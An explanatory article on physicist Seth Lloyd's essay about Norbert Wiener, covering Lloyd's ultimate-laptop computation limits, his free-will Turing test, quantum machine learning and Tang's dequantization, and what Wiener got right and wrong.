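# Seth Lloyd on Norbert Wiener and Artificial Intelligence

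## Lloyd, Wiener and the physical limits of computation

"Wrong, but More Relevant Than Ever" is an essay by Seth Lloyd, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who works on quantum computing. It is the first chapter of *Possible Minds*, an anthology on artificial intelligence that the literary agent John Brockman published in 2019. The essay is about *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a 1950 book by the mathematician Norbert Wiener about people living among ever more capable machines. Lloyd (2019) calls the book both "remarkably prescient" and "remarkably wrong". He separates Wiener's failed predictions from the warnings that still hold, and argues that the world is not close to a technological singularity, a predicted point at which self-accelerating technical progress outruns human understanding.

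Wiener (1894–1964) taught at MIT and founded cybernetics, the science of control and communication in animals and machines. He presented it to specialists in *Cybernetics* (1948) and to general readers in the 1950 book. Its central idea is feedback, in which a system measures its own output and uses the measurement to correct its next action. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room comfortable without forecasting the weather. It measures the temperature and turns the furnace on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. Wiener saw similar loops in organisms, brains and societies. In *What Would the Father of Cybernetics Think About A.I. Today?* (2019), the version of the essay published in Slate, Lloyd writes that most people now accept this picture of how living systems work.

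In *How Fast, How Small, and How Powerful?*, an interview on Brockman's website Edge, Lloyd (2001) called the attempt around 1960 to explain social systems through cybernetics "a colossal failure", because the necessary techniques did not exist and perhaps never will. Cybernetics did succeed in control theory and in the aerospace methods that put men on the Moon, and engineers absorbed those methods so fully that they stopped using the name "cybernetics". Lloyd admired Wiener's habit of treating information and energy together, and he did the same in his own best-known calculation.

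Lloyd was born in 1960. He took his doctorate at Rockefeller University in 1988 under the physicist Heinz Pagels, worked at Caltech until 1991 and at Los Alamos National Laboratory until 1994, and then joined MIT's department of mechanical engineering. In 1996 he showed that a quantum computer, which can store a bit in the state of a single atom, can efficiently simulate other quantum systems whose parts interact locally. He later worked on quantum algorithms for machine learning. His popular book *Programming the Universe* (2006) argues that the universe is itself a quantum computer. In the letter *Decision on Professor Seth Lloyd*, MIT's provost, Schmidt (2020), reported on a faculty panel's review of the donations Lloyd received from the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The panel did not find that Lloyd had tried to evade MIT's vetting or hide the donor's name, and it found no breach of policy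 in the gifts of 2005–2006 and 2017. A majority did find that he broke the conflict-of-interest policy in 2012 by failing to tell MIT of Epstein's conviction, and the provost limited his pay, fundraising and student advising for five years.

### The ultimate laptop

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, published in Nature in August 2000, Lloyd asked how powerful a computer could be if it used all its matter and energy to compute. He imagined a machine with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one liter, which he named the "ultimate laptop". He calculated its limits from the constants of nature, without considering how anyone might build it.

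The speed limit starts from what a computer does in a single operation, the elementary step of a computation, such as flipping a bit from 0 to 1. Some physical system has to move from one state to another that a measurement can reliably tell apart from the first. Physicists call two such states orthogonal. In 1998 Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy E, counted from its lowest possible energy, cannot reach an orthogonal state in less than

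t = πħ/(2E)

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10^−34 joule-seconds. More energy allows faster change.

Ng's *Spacetime foam* (2008) gives the proof in a few lines. Any state of the system is a superposition of energy levels E_n with weights p_n that add up to 1. After a time t, the overlap S between the new state and the old one has the real part Σ p_n cos(E_n t/ħ) and the imaginary part −Σ p_n sin(E_n t/ħ). For every x ≥ 0 it is true that cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Setting x = E_n t/ħ, multiplying by the weights and adding up gives

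Re S ≥ 1 − 2Et/(πħ) + (2/π) Im S

Orthogonal states have no overlap, so both parts of S are then zero, and what remains is 2Et/(πħ) ≥ 1. That is the theorem.

Lloyd takes this minimum time to be the minimum time for one operation. A logic gate, the device that carries out an operation, can then perform at most 2E/(πħ) operations per second on energy E. Adding up all the gates gives the same formula for the whole computer. A designer gains nothing by splitting the energy among many gates that work in parallel, since each of N gates gets one Nth of the energy and runs N times slower. If all the mass of the laptop is available as energy, the sum is short:

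E = mc² ≈ 9.0 × 10^16 joules

2E/(πħ) ≈ (1.8 × 10^17)/(3.3 × 10^−34) ≈ 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second

A laptop in 2000 performed about 10^10 operations per second. Lloyd gives two reasons why this was so far below the physical limit. Nearly all of a real laptop's energy is locked in the mass of its particles and does no computing, and the machine uses billions of electrons to register one bit when a single particle could do it. Some small quantum computers of the time did flip their bits as fast as the theorem allows for the energy in the interactions that flipped them, but that energy was tiny.

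### Memory, ordinary matter and black holes

Entropy sets the memory limit. A system with N distinguishable states can hold log₂ N bits. Thermodynamic entropy is the logarithm of the same number in different units, so the number of bits equals the entropy divided by k_B ln 2, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. The number of states is largest when all the matter has turned into radiation. Using a method cosmologists apply to the early universe, Lloyd found that a kilogram's worth of radiation in a liter would have a temperature of about 590 million kelvin and hold about 2 × 10^31 bits. Each bit could flip some 10^19 times a second. Ten thousand times as many kinds of particle would raise the memory estimate only tenfold.

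Such a machine would be a contained thermonuclear explosion, and keeping it accurate would be as hard as keeping it in one piece. Correcting an error means expelling a bit of disorder as heat. Lloyd calculates that the laptop would overheat unless it made fewer than one error in 10^10 operations, and that even then about 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the Sun's output, would have to flow through it.

Ordinary matter has a far lower limit. The energies that bind electrons in atoms and molecules are around one electronvolt, or 1.6 × 10^−19 joules. Substituting this energy into 2E/(πħ) gives about 10^15 operations per second. A kilogram contains around 10^25 atomic nuclei, and if each registers one bit, the total is about 10^40 operations per second. That is ten orders of magnitude below the ultimate laptop. Reaching it requires no explosion, but it does require control over every atom and a way to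 get data in and out. Lloyd estimates that at 10^12 bits per second, one pass over a memory of only 10^23 bits would take about 10,000 years.

In the one-liter machine, a bit flips about ten billion times while light crosses from one side to the other, so distant parts must work independently. Squeezing the machine shortens the crossing time. At the opposite extreme, a radius of 1.5 × 10^−27 meters, the kilogram becomes a black hole. It holds about 4 × 10^16 bits and still performs 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, but a signal can travel around it in about the time one bit takes to flip. The hole would evaporate in some 10^−19 seconds, after at most 10^32 operations, and the answer would have to be read from its radiation. Lloyd left open whether this could work even in principle. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, are more doubtful. A black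 hole has too little memory to absorb the disorder from its own errors unless the error rate is extremely low, roughly one error in 10^15 operations for one kilogram, and they call error correction apparently intractable even for very small holes.

### Jordan's objection

The theorem concerns the time a system needs to reach an orthogonal state. Lloyd also assumes that every operation requires such a change, but the physicist Stephen Jordan showed that a quantum computer can avoid it.

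Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, attaches a clock to a computation of G steps. The clock is a row of quantum bits in which the position of a single 1 marks how far the computation has got. It starts as a broad wave spread over about G positions and travels along the row like a particle moving along a line. Idle steps are added at both ends so that the wave starts before any real step and finishes after all of them. The system passes through only about three orthogonal states during the run, however large G is, yet it completes all G steps. A broad wave also has very little energy. In the basic version, the energy falls as 1/G² while the speed falls only as 1/G, so the ratio of speed to energy grows in proportion to G, without limit. In Jordan's worked example, a measurement at the end gives the finished result with a probability of at least 88%.

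Jordan thinks it unlikely that physics permits unlimited speed. In his designs, the absolute speed does not rise with G unless the forces between the parts also grow stronger, and nobody knew whether such a machine could tolerate noise. He adds that limits on how densely bits can be packed and how fast signals can travel may restore a limit on speed. For ordinary matter, that limit can be roughly estimated. With 10^25 atoms in a liter, neighbors are about 5 × 10^−10 meters apart, and light covers that distance in about 1.5 × 10^−18 seconds. Neighboring bits could then interact at most about 7 × 10^17 times a second, several hundred times Lloyd's figure of 10^15.

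*Quantum speed limits* (2017), a review of the field, describes Lloyd's use of the theorem and Jordan's point that energy alone does not determine how fast a computer can run. Reilly and Lloyd restate the original bound as a consequence of the theorem and do not cite Jordan. Jordan's objection seriously weakens the claim that energy by itself limits computing. It matters much less for the machines people build, because a conventional logic gate moves to an orthogonal state each time it switches.

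### How long growth could last

Lloyd ended his paper with a forecast that he called highly unlikely to come true. If Moore's law continued to hold, he wrote, computers would take 250 years to close the gap of forty orders of magnitude between a laptop and the ultimate laptop. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, but Lloyd used the name more loosely, for the growth of computing power in general.

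The arithmetic is sound. A factor of 10^40 is about 133 doublings, since each factor of ten takes 3.32. The preprint of the paper gives a doubling time of two years, which makes 266 years, and the printed version gives 18 months, which makes 199. Lloyd's figure of 250 years corresponds to a doubling every 22 or 23 months.

Computing capacity for AI has grown much faster than that. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months. It also finds that the computing power of the largest single AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The table repeats Lloyd's calculation at each rate, starting from his laptop's 10^10 operations per second.

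| What doubles | Doubling time | Years to the ultimate laptop (10^50) | Years to the ordinary-matter ceiling (10^40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power, preprint figure | 24 months | 266 | 199 |
| Computing power, printed figure | 18 months | 199 | 149 |
| AI computing power sold per quarter | 9 months | 100 | 75 |
| Largest AI data center | 7 months | 78 | 58 |

The last two rows measure something different from the first two. Lloyd's limit applies to one kilogram of matter, but the industry's total capacity grows whenever someone buys more chips, and a data center grows when its owner adds another hall. Neither kind of growth brings any single chip closer to the limit, so computers are approaching it more slowly than the last two rows suggest.

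Today's computers are also far below Lloyd's limit. Epoch AI puts the largest data center at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip commonly used as a yardstick. At roughly 10^15 arithmetic operations per second per chip, the site performs about 1.5 × 10^21 per second. One kilogram of ordinary matter computing at Lloyd's limit would be several billion billion times faster. Even if each arithmetic operation takes a thousand bit flips, the factor stays above 10^15.

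The limits rule out endless growth in computing power, so any argument about the future of AI that needs infinite computing power fails. They do not constrain the next few decades or show how much computation intelligence needs. In the Edge interview, Lloyd guessed that his own brain processes about 10^15 bits per second. If that is right, a kilogram of ordinary matter could process as much as 10^25 brains. Limits that high leave ample room for machines far beyond any human, which matters for Lloyd's later dispute with the philosopher David Chalmers, in which he used physical limits to argue against the idea of a singularity.

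Computers will reach other limits much sooner, including one set by heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit at temperature T releases at least k_B T ln 2 of energy, about 3 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. A modern transistor dissipates about 10^−16 joules per operation, by Reilly and Lloyd's figures. The energy efficiency of conventional chips could therefore improve by a factor of about 30,000, or 15 doublings, before they reach Landauer's limit. Reversible computing, which erases no bits, could in principle use even less energy per operation.

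The limit set by electricity supply is closer still. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. A one-gigawatt site that kept doubling at this rate would need the world's entire electricity supply, roughly 3,500 gigawatts on average, within ten years. Chip supply is already slowing the trend. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and about 2.5-fold a year since.

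Reilly and Lloyd draw a bolder conclusion from the same physics. Training a large language model takes megawatts, roughly 10^5 times the 20 or so watts a human brain uses, and they infer from this gap that scaling current designs is not the path to artificial general intelligence. The comparison is uneven, because a model is trained once and can then run in millions of copies, while the 20 watts power a single brain. A large distance from the physical limit could also equally mean that engineers still have plenty of waste to remove, rather than that a design has stopped improving.

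### A Turing test for free will

Lloyd has also used the theory of computation to set a limit of another kind, on what a machine or a person can know about its own decisions. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, written for a volume on the centenary of the mathematician Alan Turing, does not try to settle whether free will exists. It asks why people feel that they have it, and which machines might come to the same view of themselves. The test has four questions, which the candidate answers privately:

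1. Am I a decider, something that takes in information, processes it and issues a decision?
2. Do I decide by recursive reasoning, meaning any process that a computer could in principle simulate?
3. Can I model, at least in part, my own behavior and that of other deciders?
4. Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

Lloyd argues that anything that truthfully answers yes to the first three questions and no to the fourth is likely to believe that it has free will. The fourth question is a check, because a candidate that meets the first three conditions and answers yes to the fourth must be lying.

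The reason lies in the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever, so no general method can tell whether a decider will ever reach a decision. Real deciders have deadlines, so Lloyd adds a version with a time limit. Suppose a program could predict, within a time T, the yes or no that any decider reaches within T. Someone could then build a decider that runs this program on itself and gives the opposite answer. The prediction would be wrong, so no such program exists, and any general method of prediction must sometimes take longer than the decision itself. The proof also holds in a deterministic world. In Lloyd's view, quantum randomness would not make decisions freer, since a coin toss is no freer than a calculation.

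The result applies to general methods of prediction, and particular decisions can still be predictable. Lloyd concedes this with an example from a restaurant in Santa Fe, where he studied the menu at length and felt entirely free, but always ordered the same half plate of chile rellenos, as his wife knew he would.

A thermostat fails the test because, although it is a decider, it has only two internal states and cannot model anything, including itself. A phone's operating system comes much closer to passing. It decides which programs run and when to interrupt them, can carry out any computation given enough memory, and must represent itself to some degree to allot memory and processor time to its own work. It cannot predict the outcome of its scheduling without running the scheduling program. In 2013 it lacked only the ability to answer questions about these capacities and limits, which Lloyd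 attributed to its programmers' choice. He adds that passing would not make a phone conscious, and that a trivial device wired to reply "yes, yes, yes, no" would give the right answers without meeting any of the conditions. A chatbot can now give the same four answers, so those answers alone are not evidence that it can model its own behavior.

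## Lloyd on deep learning and quantum machine learning

In 2013, Lloyd was designing algorithms for quantum machine learning, the use of quantum computers to find patterns in data. In 2015, he wrote on Edge that deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on examples, was shallow. Deep learning was already the leading form of machine learning on ordinary computers.

### Broad but shallow

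Lloyd's short essay *Shallow Learning* (2015) starts with surveillance. He wrote that Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft spy on everyone, but that machines do the spying, which somehow makes it seem more sanitary. These "e-spies", as he called them, connect the personal data that people hand over, look for patterns, most of them fairly simple, and suggest what to buy. In his example, someone who has bought two tons of nitrogen fertilizer sees a pop-up window recommending detonators.

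Lloyd put the computing power behind this at about an exaflop, a billion billion (10^18) arithmetic operations per second, without giving a source. He said this was also the combined power of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. TOP500's *November 2014* (2014), the ranking current when he wrote, gives their total as 309 petaflops, or 0.31 exaflops, so his figure for the supercomputers was too high by a factor of three. He also equated an exaflop with the combined power of one smartphone for every human. Divided among some 7.3 billion people, an exaflop is about 140 million operations per second each. Phone processors of the time ran at more than a billion cycles per second, so a real phone was at least several times faster.

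When Lloyd first heard of deep learning, he hoped machines would reveal something about truth, beauty and love. Then he learned that "deep" refers to the number of layers in a neural network. His main example is handwriting recognition. In the 1980s, neural networks struggled to tell a scrawled 7 from a scrawled 5, and researchers said they needed much larger computers and millions of examples instead of thousands. By 2015 they had both, and the networks could tell the digits apart. Lloyd concluded that deep learning is "informationally broad" but "conceptually shallow", because it processes vast amounts of data to learn what human brains already knew.

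Lloyd's history also supports a different conclusion, that adding data and computing power would keep working. The researchers had predicted that this would solve the problem, and by Lloyd's own account they were right. He gave no reason why it should work only for handwriting, and it has since enabled deep learning to do far more.

### The 2009 algorithm for linear equations

In a talk that Edge published in October 2019 as *Communal Intelligence*, Lloyd explained what drew him to quantum machine learning. Many learning methods multiply huge vectors of data by huge matrices, apply a nonlinear step and repeat. Quantum mechanics has the same ingredients. Quantum systems also produce statistics that no classical system can, so perhaps they could recognize patterns that no classical computer can. Six or seven years before the talk, he and his postdocs began with methods for clustering and classifying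 data, then moved on to regression and other standard tools. These tools are older and simpler than deep learning, and speeding them up would not have addressed his complaint about shallow concepts.

The work built on *Quantum algorithm for linear systems of equations* (Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd, 2008), which Physical Review Letters published in 2009. The paper considered the problem Ax = b, where A is an N × N matrix of known numbers, b is a list of N known numbers, and x is a list of N unknowns. An ordinary computer needs at least about N steps just to write out x. The quantum algorithm is faster because it doesn't write out x.

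It first stores b in the amplitudes of a quantum state. A register of n quantum bits, or qubits, has 2^n amplitudes, so 40 qubits can hold a list of about 10^12 numbers. The algorithm then uses the eigenvectors of A, the directions in which A only stretches or shrinks a vector. The factor by which it does so is the eigenvalue, λ. Solving the equations means splitting b into components along these directions and dividing each component by its eigenvalue. If A halves vectors in some direction, for instance, x has twice as much of that direction as b does. The quantum computer does this in three steps:

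1. It lets the state evolve as if A described the energy of a physical system. Each component then changes at a rate that depends on its eigenvalue, and a standard procedure called phase estimation records the eigenvalues in a second register.
2. It rotates an extra qubit so that the amplitude for the result 1 is proportional to 1/λ.
3. It undoes the phase estimation and measures the extra qubit. If the result is 1, the first register now holds x. If not, the run has failed and must start again.

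The output is a quantum state whose amplitudes are proportional to the entries of x. Measuring it gives a single position i, with probability proportional to x_i². Recovering all N entries would require running the algorithm at least N times, which would remove its advantage. But the state can be used to quickly estimate some overall property of the solution. *New Developments in Quantum Algorithms* (2010), a survey, gives the simple case in which every unknown is either 1 or −1 and the state is used to estimate what share of them are −1.

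The running time grows roughly as

log(N) · s² · κ² / ε

where s is the largest number of nonzero entries in any row of A, ε is the permitted error, and κ is the condition number, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. A good classical method, conjugate gradients, takes about N · s · √κ · log(1/ε) steps on favorable matrices. Suppose that s = 10, κ = 100 and ε = 0.01, and ignore constant factors. For 10^12 unknowns the formulas give about 4 × 10^9 quantum steps and 5 × 10^14 classical ones. For a million unknowns they give 2 × 10^9 and 5 × 10^8, so the quantum computer loses.

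An exponential speedup therefore requires a sparse matrix, one with few nonzero entries per row, and a quick way to compute those entries. The condition number must stay small as N grows, and the computer must prepare the state for b quickly. The user must also need only a summary of the solution. Childs, Kothari and Somma (2015), in *Quantum algorithm for systems of linear equations with exponentially improved dependence*, later reduced how the running time grows with precision, from a power of 1/ε to a power of log(1/ε).

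When the conditions hold, a classical computer probably cannot solve the equations as fast. Harrow and his co-authors showed how to encode any quantum computation in a sparse matrix, so that solving the equations reproduces the result of the computation. A classical algorithm with the same scaling could therefore simulate any quantum computer efficiently, which specialists strongly doubt is possible.

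### Quantum principal component analysis

Principal component analysis finds the few directions in which a dataset varies most. In a table of film ratings, one such direction might separate viewers who like horror from those who avoid it. Lloyd, Mohseni and Rebentrost (2013) gave a quantum version of this method in *Quantum principal component analysis*, which Nature Physics published in 2014.

They started with the problem of studying an unknown quantum state from many copies of it. The state is described by a density matrix, ρ, which has the same mathematical form as the table of correlations that the ordinary method analyzes. They used the copies to analyze the state itself. The computer takes one copy and a second quantum system, swaps the two very slightly, and discards the copy. After many repetitions with fresh copies, the second system has evolved as if ρ described its energy. Phase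 estimation can then pick out the eigenvectors of ρ, and those with the largest eigenvalues are the principal components. Finding them to accuracy ε takes on the order of 1/ε³ copies, or about a million for an accuracy of 0.01. For data with d dimensions and R important components, the time grows as R log d.

Ordinary data, such as film ratings, must first be converted into quantum states. The paper assumes this is done with a quantum random access memory (qRAM), a device that accepts a superposition of many addresses and returns the data stored at all of them, also in superposition. The method also assumes that a few eigenvalues dominate. If all of them are about 1/d, the running time grows in proportion to d and the speedup disappears.

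*Quantum algorithms for supervised and unsupervised machine learning* (2013), a companion paper by the same three authors, includes a method that assigns a data point to the cluster with the nearest center. Lloyd also co-wrote *Quantum Machine Learning* (2016), a review with Biamonte, Wittek and colleagues that appeared in Nature in 2017.

### Tang's classical algorithms

In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm for recommending products, the problem that Netflix and Amazon face. The input is a huge table of users and products with most of the ratings missing. The algorithm assumes that the full table has low rank, meaning that a small number of patterns can account for everyone's tastes. Its running time grows only with the logarithm of the table's size. The quantum computing theorist Scott Aaronson considered it arguably the best candidate for an exponential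 quantum speedup on a practical learning problem.

Aaronson asked Ewin Tang, an undergraduate at the University of Texas at Austin, to prove that no classical algorithm could do as well. As Aaronson recounts in *Customers who liked this quantum recommendation engine might also like its dequantization*, Tang tried for a year and then found a classical algorithm that could. Tang was 18 when the result appeared in July 2018. The guaranteed running time included exponents of 33 and 24, which would make the algorithm impractical, but Aaronson expected it to run much faster than the guarantee.

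It relies on length-squared sampling, which draws entries from a vector with probabilities proportional to their squares. For the vector (3, 4), the squares are 9 and 16, which sum to 25, so a draw returns the first position with probability 9/25 and the second with probability 16/25. The quantum state that encodes this vector has amplitudes 3/5 and 4/5, and measuring it returns the two positions with the same probabilities. A classical computer that can sample this way can therefore imitate measurements of the quantum state without having the state. In *An overview of quantum-inspired classical sampling*, Tang also gives the classical computer access to any entry and to the vector's length, here 5.

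Sampling is fast if the computer stores the squares in a binary tree. For (3, 4), the top of the tree holds 25 and its two branches hold 9 and 16. The computer picks a random number between 0 and 25 and goes left if the number is below 9. For a vector with a million entries, about 20 such choices are enough. Kerenidis and Prakash had already assumed that the ratings were stored in a tree like this, so Tang's algorithm needed no further assumption.

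A few samples can replace a long calculation. The inner product of (3, 4) and (1, 2) is 3 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 11. The algorithm estimates it by drawing a position from the first vector, dividing the second vector's entry there by the first's, and multiplying by 25. The result is 25/3 with probability 9/25 and 25/2 with probability 16/25, which averages to 11. Halving the error takes about four times as many draws, however long the vectors are. For a matrix, the algorithm samples rows and columns in a similar way and analyzes the small matrix they form. This works when the matrix has low rank or is close to it, because a small sample can then capture its main patterns.

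Tang's *Quantum-inspired classical algorithms for principal component analysis and supervised clustering* (2018) applied the same approach to the two methods that Lloyd, Mohseni and Rebentrost had published in 2013. Researchers call this dequantization, which means finding a classical algorithm that nearly matches a quantum one when it has comparable access to the data. The classical versions are only polynomially slower, meaning that their running time is at most a fixed power of the quantum one. That power is two for clustering, but the gap is wider for principal component analysis. If K is the ratio of the data's total squared size to that of the smallest component sought, the quantum time grows in proportion to K and the proven classical bound grows as K^12. Both still grow only with the logarithm of the size of the data, which refuted the claims of exponential speedup in Lloyd's two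 papers.

Tang compares quantum and classical algorithms on the principle that neither should get credit for help in loading its data. If the quantum algorithm receives its input as a prepared quantum state, the classical algorithm should receive samples. Tang also argues that samples will nearly always be easier to supply in practice, partly because preparing the states requires a quantum computer.

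### Lloyd's response and a practical test

Lloyd joined the work on classical algorithms within months. In *Quantum-inspired low-rank stochastic regression with logarithmic dependence on the dimension*, Gilyén, Lloyd and Tang (2018) gave a classical counterpart, for low-rank matrices, of the quantum algorithm for linear equations. One use they suggested was choosing an investment portfolio, a task for which Lloyd and Rebentrost had proposed an exponentially faster quantum method that same year. The guaranteed running time was again daunting, growing with the 16th power of the condition number and the sixth power of the rank.

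Arrazola, Delgado and colleagues (2019), in *Quantum-inspired algorithms in practice*, tested whether such methods are useful. Lloyd was one of the four authors, all of whom had ties to Xanadu, a quantum computing company in Toronto. They wrote the algorithms in Python and compared them with a direct calculation, using random numbers, the prices of 474 stocks in the S&P 500 index, and the MovieLens collection of film ratings.

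| Problem | Matrix size | Time, sampling method | Time, direct calculation | Typical error of sampling method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random matrix of rank 5 | 40,000 × 20,000 | 2,470 s | 5,193 s | 9% |
| Stock portfolio | 475 × 475 | 114 s | 0.15 s | 74% |
| Film ratings | 611 × 9,724 | 156 s | 2.0 s | 71% |

The sampling method performed better only on the random matrix, which the team had built with a low rank and a condition number of 5. On the real data it was slower and very inaccurate. The team also tested matrices with 2^50 (about 10^15) rows, defined by a formula so that the computer could calculate any entry as needed. With rank and condition number both 3, the algorithm finished in 4.3 hours with an average error of 41% in the solution. With both at 10, it took 29 hours and the error exceeded 400%. Even so, it ran far faster than its guarantee, which implied about 10^22 operations.

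Arrazola and colleagues concluded that the classical methods work well only for enormous matrices of very low rank and condition number, and they doubted whether such data occur in practice. They wrote that real data are often sparse and of high rank, which suits quantum algorithms. Their own examples give limited support to the claim that real data suit quantum algorithms, because the stock matrix has a condition number of about 22,000 and the 2009 algorithm slows down with the square of that number. They acknowledged that large condition numbers are hard for every technique. Their code was also a first attempt, and later work such as *An improved quantum-inspired algorithm for linear regression* (2020) refined the classical methods.

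### The trillion-row matrix

The test appeared in May 2019. In the October talk, Lloyd still promised large gains from encoding data in a quantum state, and he did not mention the classical algorithms he had helped to write. He said that Google's quantum computer of about 50 qubits could in principle diagonalize a 10^12 by 10^12 matrix (find its eigenvectors and eigenvalues), which would ordinarily take "Avogadro's number of operations", about 6 × 10^23.

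Lloyd's figure for a classical computer is too low by a factor of about a trillion. Such a matrix has 10^24 entries, so Avogadro's number is roughly the number of steps needed just to read each entry once. Standard methods of diagonalizing an N × N matrix take about N³ steps, or 10^36 here. An exaflop computer would need some 30 billion years to perform that many operations, more than twice the age of the universe.

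The mistake works against his own case, but the comparison has other problems that favor it. The quantum computer would produce a state from which a user could sample a few eigenvectors or estimate some of their properties, not a list of all trillion. Reading the matrix's 10^24 entries at a billion per second would also take about 30 million years. The task is feasible only if a formula or simple structure generates the entries, and such structure can help classical computers too. In the May test, ordinary processors had handled matrices with a thousand times as many rows, though only very simple ones and with large errors.

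Fifty qubits would also barely be enough. A vector with 10^12 entries takes up 40 of them, which leaves ten for the eigenvalues and everything else. The 2013 method for principal component analysis swaps two systems of equal size, so it would need at least 80 qubits.

### Which speedups survive

*A Quantum-Inspired Dequantization Method for Diagonally Weighted Matrix Functions* (2026) extends dequantization to another quantum learning method, one that chooses random features suited to the data. According to *Scalable Quantum Machine Learning* (2026), the exponential speedup for a broad class of linear-algebra tasks has shrunk to a polynomial one, which is large in some cases. That could still matter in practice if the quantum hardware is fast enough to keep the advantage.

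The 2009 algorithm has held up better than the methods built on it. Tang thinks it unlikely that anyone will fully dequantize sparse matrix inversion, because it has been proven to be able to encode any quantum computation. The algorithm's original conditions still apply, and few learning problems are known to meet them all. *When Quantum Meets AI* (2026) describes how the loading problem and dequantization turned researchers toward quantum neural networks and related models that can run on small, noisy machines. These also face classical competition, since a classical model can sometimes match a quantum one without simulating its circuit. By the standard in *Prospects for quantum advantage in machine learning from the representability of functions* (2025), a quantum model must predict significantly better than the best efficient classical model for the same task.

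Quantum principal component analysis keeps its advantage for studying unknown quantum states, the problem for which Lloyd, Mohseni and Rebentrost first presented it. Tang's algorithms look up individual entries of the data, which is impossible with a quantum state that comes from an experiment. *Quantum Deep Learning* (2026), a review, therefore warns that Tang's model may be the wrong comparison for data that are quantum from the start. *Accelerating Quantum Algorithms with Precomputation* (2023) notes that on such data the method is exponentially faster than any classical algorithm with access only to single copies of the state.

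*Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (2026), the most important recent result for ordinary data, proves that a small quantum computer can classify huge datasets and reduce their dimensions while reading random samples one at a time. The computer needs no qRAM, because it builds the quantum access it needs from the samples as they arrive. Any classical machine that predicts equally well must be exponentially larger, even with unlimited time. This is compatible with Tang's results, because Tang's algorithms keep the whole dataset in memory and the theorem is about machines too small to do so. The theorem therefore does not show that quantum computers are faster when a classical machine can store all the data. It does support Lloyd's hope that quantum computers could learn from ordinary data in ways that classical machines of similar size cannot.

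## What Lloyd's 2019 essay says Wiener got right and wrong

*Possible Minds* grew out of John Brockman's reading of Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings*. He owned a first edition but did not open it until the spring of 2016, when its foresight shocked him. That September he met some of the future contributors at a hotel in Washington, Connecticut. In the end 25 people wrote essays, and Brockman let each decide whether to discuss Wiener. The psychologist Pinker calls Wiener's book the touchstone of the volume, but the group disagreed about its merits. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who had known Wiener, said that Wiener "got almost everything right". Neil Gershenfeld, who directs MIT's Center for Bits and Atoms, told the first meeting that he hated the book.

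Lloyd's chapter is the first in the anthology. The Slate adaptation omits several passages that appear in the manuscript of the whole book, Epstein Exposed's *Deep Thinking* (2025), which has the anthology's working title. In these passages, Lloyd writes that Wiener expected people to hand control of society to an artificial intelligence, which would then wreak havoc. He also describes Wiener's fear that workers who lost their jobs to machines would revolt, and imagines what Wiener would think of the world today.

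The 1950 edition of Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* is blunt and political. The 1954 edition is milder and more philosophical, and it drops the original last chapter, "Voices of Rigidity". Brockman attributes the changes to pressure from Wiener's peers. The historian Steve Heims, who wrote the introduction to a 1989 reprint, instead cites the anti-communist climate of 1954 and adds that Wiener was busy with other projects and took little interest in the revision.

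### Information, prediction and neural networks

Lloyd praises Wiener most for seeing that information is central to complex systems. These systems stay stable because their parts keep exchanging signals, and they become unstable when these feedback loops fail. This was a remarkable idea when the first digital computers had just appeared.

The historian of science David Kaiser agrees that Wiener foresaw a networked world, but finds his idea of information closer to the 19th century than to the 21st. Kaiser's chapter compares Wiener with Claude Shannon, the Bell Labs engineer who founded information theory in 1948. Shannon measured information in bits, by the number of messages a sender could have chosen, regardless of what they meant. Wiener borrowed this mathematics but usually treated information as something with meaning. He thought information had to tell the community something new,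 and that schoolboys disliked Shakespeare because his lines had become clichés.

Wiener's mixing of information with entropy led to a poor forecast. Shannon's information has the same mathematical form as entropy, which is not conserved, so Wiener concluded that information was unsuited to being a military secret or a commodity. Digital piracy has partly borne him out, but Google and Facebook have made enormous profits by stockpiling clicks and "likes". The inference was weak from the start, because goods that don't last, such as milk, can still be sold.

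Lloyd also praises Wiener's wartime work on anti-aircraft fire. A shell takes many seconds to reach a bomber, so the gunner has to aim where the plane will be. Wiener's method predicts that position from a weighted sum of measurements of the plane's recent path, using the weights that minimize the average squared error. Suppose a plane's deviations from a straight course have a correlation of 0.8 from one second to the next. If the prediction uses only the latest measurement, the best guess for the next deviation is 0.8 times the current one. The average squared error is then 1 − 0.8² = 36% of what it would be if the gunner assumed a straight course.

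An aircraft's path reflects its pilot's habits, so a machine that predicts the path is partly predicting a person. The military never fielded Wiener's device, but his mathematics became standard in engineering. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a 1960 article in *Science*, Wiener applied similar reasoning to games and war. A chess player can exploit an opponent's known habits, just as Admiral Nelson exploited the inexperience of the navies he fought.

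Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts wrote their founding paper on neural networks in Chicago and published it in 1943. Pitts came to MIT that year and McCulloch in 1952. Lloyd writes that Wiener recruited them, and he mistakenly places their pioneering research at MIT.

Wiener's 1960 article, which describes how a program learned to play checkers, has a closer link to deep learning. The program scored possible moves by giving numerical weights to factors such as pieces gained and mobility. From time to time it stopped playing, reviewed past games and changed the weights to fit the games that had ended in wins. After 10 to 20 hours it could beat its programmer. Deep learning also adjusts weights in response to results, though it has billions of them. Gershenfeld credits Wiener with recognizing the role of feedback in learning, but says he missed the role of representation, the way a system encodes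 its data so that it can handle cases it has never seen.

### Computer prices and chess

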